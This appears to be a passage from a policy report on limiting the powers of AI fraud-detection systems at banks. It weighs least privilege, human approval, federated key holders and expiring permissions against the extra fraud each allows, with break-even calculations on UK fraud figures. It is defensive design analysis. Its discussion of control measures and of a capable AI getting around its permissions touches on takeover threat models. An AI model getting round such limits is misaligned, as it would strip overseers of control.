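Least privilege can make human approval less effective. In Noyan's test, automatic scoping withheld a necessary permission in 23 of 100 tasks. At that rate, an AI that handled 22,000 alerts a day and asked a person for help whenever it lacked a permission would send reviewers about 5,000 extra requests a day, and they would probably examine each request less carefully. The AI could instead use a weaker power it already has, such as imposing a short delay.

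Federation multiplies the keys. Eight banks with five key holders each have 40 keys to issue, protect and replace. If each panel has the same 94 percent chance of gathering three signatures as in the earlier example, all eight can do so only about 62 percent of the time:

0.942^8 ≈ 0.62

In the other 38 percent of cases, at least one bank would respond late, and thieves could route money through it. In return, someone who captured one panel could freeze accounts at only one bank.

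The banks could recover much of the lost speed by agreeing on a joint response in advance. When one bank sends a signed warning about an account, the others could delay payments to that account for an hour without consulting their key holders. A false warning would spread just as quickly, so each bank should need its own evidence to extend the delay beyond the hour.

In a federated system, if the banks' permissions expired on different days, criminals could move to whichever bank had just lost its defenses. It is safer for each power to expire on the same day at every bank, with different powers expiring on different days.

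### The break-even rule

Limits are worth having if:

cut in yearly probability of takeover or abuse × loss it would cause > yearly cost of the extra crime

The UK Treasury calls a break-even figure a "switching value". Designing Buildings' *Switching value* quotes the Treasury's definition, the point at which a proposal goes from recommended to "being pointless".

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded 248,070 UK cases in 2025 of push-payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Victims lost £576.4 million, 19 percent more than in 2024, according to its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Losses rose again in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reported. Frontier Economics found a fall after October 2024 because it counts scams when they happen, while UK Finance counts them when a bank closes the claim. Investment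 scams can take years to come to light, so many of the losses in UK Finance's 2025 total come from scams that began earlier.

Suppose the limits allow an extra £50 million of crime a year, about 9 percent of the UK's push-payment losses, and a captured national system would cost £50 billion. The break-even cut in probability is:

£50 million ÷ £50 billion = 0.001

The limits are worth having if they reduce the chance of capture by more than 0.1 percentage points a year. If 30 countries ran similar systems, a reduction of that size would prevent about one capture every 33 years.

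A small loss of effectiveness would cost £50 million. In 2025, UK banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorized fraud, in which someone other than the customer makes the payment, and lost £703.4 million to it. So they stopped about 70 percent of the money criminals tried to steal. Each percentage point is worth about £24 million, so limits that reduced the rate to 68 percent would use up nearly all of the £50 million.

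Governments already accept costs of this size. Frontier Economics estimates that the UK's reimbursement rule costs payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year for prevention and administration, while the fraud it covers fell by £73 million. But criminals may have moved some of that fraud elsewhere. If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, the net fall would be £34 million, less than the rule costs. Frontier could not determine how much of the rise the rule had caused, so the rule's net cost is still hard to estimate, even with the policy in force and data from many banks.

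The break-even point also depends on what counts as a cost. Jagtiani and colleagues cite an estimate by LexisNexis, which sells fraud-prevention services, that each dollar lost to fraud costs North American financial institutions $5.75, counting staff, legal fees and damage to their reputation. At that ratio, £50 million of extra theft would cost about £290 million, and the limits would have to reduce the chance of capture by nearly 0.6 points to break even.

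Limits also prevent ordinary mistakes, which lowers the break-even cut. PYMNTS's *Fraud Is Moving Beyond Transactions to Attack Identity* describes a survey in which a third of organizations reported high or very high false-positive rates. If caps and quick releases spared honest customers £20 million of harm a year, the net cost would be £30 million and the break-even cut would be 0.06 points.

A £50 million cost can pass the break-even test and still be more than the best amount to spend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a 2002 result by the economists Gordon and Loeb to controls on AI agents. Under broad assumptions, an organization should spend no more than about 37 percent of the loss it expects without protection, because the last part of a risk is the most expensive to remove. If the extra crime counts as spending, a £50 million cost is justified only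 when the expected loss is at least £136 million a year. If capture would cause a £50 billion loss, the yearly chance of capture without limits must be at least 0.27 percent.

### Numbers that nobody knows

The probability of capture is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has counted how many systems like the one in Athens ran safely.

A break-even figure can still help if every plausible estimate falls on the same side of it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates that the yearly risk of death from biological catastrophes would have to be 0.16 percent to cancel the benefits of science. Forecasts from people with strong forecasting records implied a risk of 0.0021 percent, and forecasts from subject experts implied 0.0385 percent. These estimates differ by a factor of 18, but both are well below the break-even point, so under either one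 the benefits of science outweigh this risk. Estimates for a captured fraud system, however, might well fall on both sides of 0.1 points.

For comparison, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* allows 1 percent a year for all catastrophic risk when comparing present and future benefits. To be worth it, limits on defensive AI would have to remove a risk one-tenth that size. That seems like a lot of risk for one country's fraud system, although the Treasury did not intend its allowance to measure takeovers.

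Counting smaller abuses makes the test easier to pass. Suppose officials misuse the system about once every 20 years, at a cost of £500 million each time, and the limits halve that risk. This saves an average of £12.5 million a year. To justify the remaining £37.5 million, the limits would have to cut the risk of a takeover by 0.075 points.

The possible loss may also be too large to put a value on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that even if the chance of AI causing human extinction is around 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid it. In a cost-benefit comparison, a loss that large would justify almost any limit, including a ban on automated fraud detection. Supporters of fast authority can make the same argument against limits, because if weak defenses could also lead to the collapse of institutions, both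 sides of the comparison include an enormous loss.

The rule can still rank limits in that case, because the size of the loss doesn't affect the ranking. A limit that cuts the probability by 0.02 points for £2 million is better value than one that cuts it by 0.05 points for £50 million, whether a takeover would cost £50 billion or a thousand times that. Under the Treasury's guidance, a decision cannot rest on priced costs and benefits alone, according to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*.

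Crime losses may also rise faster than the rule assumes. If a surge overwhelmed UK banks and they stopped only half of attempted unauthorized fraud, they would lose about £480 million more a year, and the break-even cut would rise to nearly 1 point. Greater success would probably also lead criminals to make more attempts. If the extra crime also weakens institutions, the benefit of a limit could disappear. For example, a limit that cuts the chance of capture by 0.1 points has no net benefit if it raises the chance of an equally costly collapse by the same amount.

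### How each view would fill in the numbers

None of the three views comes with published figures for this rule, so the numbers below are guesses that fit each side's arguments. The third view is divided between people who want to harden targets and people who fear superintelligence.

| View | Extra crime a year | Cut in yearly probability | Value of the cut at £50 billion | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
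| Fast authority | £300 million | 0.02 points | £10 million | No |
| Narrow authority | £50 million | 0.5 points | £250 million | Yes |
| Hardening targets | £10 million | 0.05 points | £25 million | Yes, if hardening comes first |
| Superintelligence | £50 million | Almost none | Almost nothing | No |

The fast and narrow sides' estimates of crime differ by a factor of six. Their estimates of the probability of abuse differ by a factor of 25, because supporters of fast authority expect testing and supervision to prevent most of it. A trial could measure the crime within a year or two, but the result might matter more to the narrow side. If the trial found that the limits cost £300 million, they would not be worth it even on that side's own estimate of the risk. Supporters of fast authority would still reject the limits at £50 million, because they value the protection at only £10 million.

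People who want to harden targets would rather stop scams before they reach anyone. UK Finance reports that 66 percent of push-payment fraud begins online and another 17 percent through phone networks. It wants technology companies to pay more of the cost, which would help its member banks, since they have to reimburse victims.

Singapore's results give this view some support. Scam losses there fell by 17.9 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. The police credit several measures, including orders requiring Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation scams and faster disruption of scam websites. The same percentage fall in UK push-payment losses would save about £103 million a year, twice the cost of the limits in the example. A country that achieved this could impose strict limits and still have less crime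 than before.

The last row applies only to an AI capable enough to get around its permissions. People can fear such an AI and still use the narrow side's numbers for the fraud models that banks run today.

### Which limits are cheap, and when speed matters

The least burdensome limits apply to things a defensive AI rarely needs to do in a hurry. A bank loses almost no ability to stop fraud if its AI cannot edit its own caps or send police officers. Recording an account's settings before a freeze and putting an end date in a credential also add little work. Human approval is a small burden when requests are rare, as with Singapore's 12 orders in seven and a half months.

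Limits are burdensome when they apply to frequent actions. Requiring prior approval for every payment delay would take a large staff, and the fastest thefts would still succeed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives elaborate review of low-stakes actions as an example of misplaced spending. Tight caps do little harm on a quiet day but a lot in a surge. Refusing any central view of payments mainly weakens the defense against crimes that span several banks, as Project Hertha found.

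Keeping enough staff to take over from the AI is a less visible expense. Jagtiani and colleagues report that fraud operations often cost 10 to 15 percent more in the first six to 12 months after a bank adopts AI, partly because the bank runs two systems at once. They expect costs to fall later, but costs will fall less at a bank that keeps enough reviewers to take over if the AI's permission lapses.

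Whether an approval step is worth having can depend on how fast attackers move. Jagtiani and colleagues write that traditional wire fraud took two or three days, while fraud using deepfakes often takes less than 90 minutes. Waiting two hours for approval does very little harm in the first case, but in the second all the money may be gone by then.

But most push-payment losses in the UK come from slower frauds. Of the £576.4 million lost, only £5.6 million went to impersonation of chief executives, the kind of fraud that cost Arup $25 million. About £437 million went to scams such as fake investments, romances and sales, in which victims paid the person they meant to pay. Many of these scams develop over weeks or months, so waiting a few hours for a person to phone the customer does little harm. The call may not stop the payment, since UK Finance says people who trust the recipient often pay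 despite warnings.

Card fraud requires much faster decisions. UK Finance counted about 3.8 million cases in 2025, with an average loss of £158. No bank could have a person approve each decision while the customer waits at a checkout. Each mistake is small and usually easy to correct, so letting the AI act alone makes sense even to someone very worried about takeover. It also makes sense to let the AI isolate a computer for an hour when an intruder could reach the next one within seconds.

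The hardest case is an attack that is both fast and large, such as one on thousands of accounts at once. If the AI had to wait for the key holders, the money would be lost, but if it could freeze all the accounts by itself, that power could be used in a takeover. The AI could instead pause outgoing payments from the affected accounts for two hours, within a cap people had set beforehand, while the key holders decided whether to approve a freeze. If they could not be reached, the payments would go ahead. Some money would be lost that way, but an attacker who captured the AI could not keep the accounts frozen by cutting off the key holders' phones.
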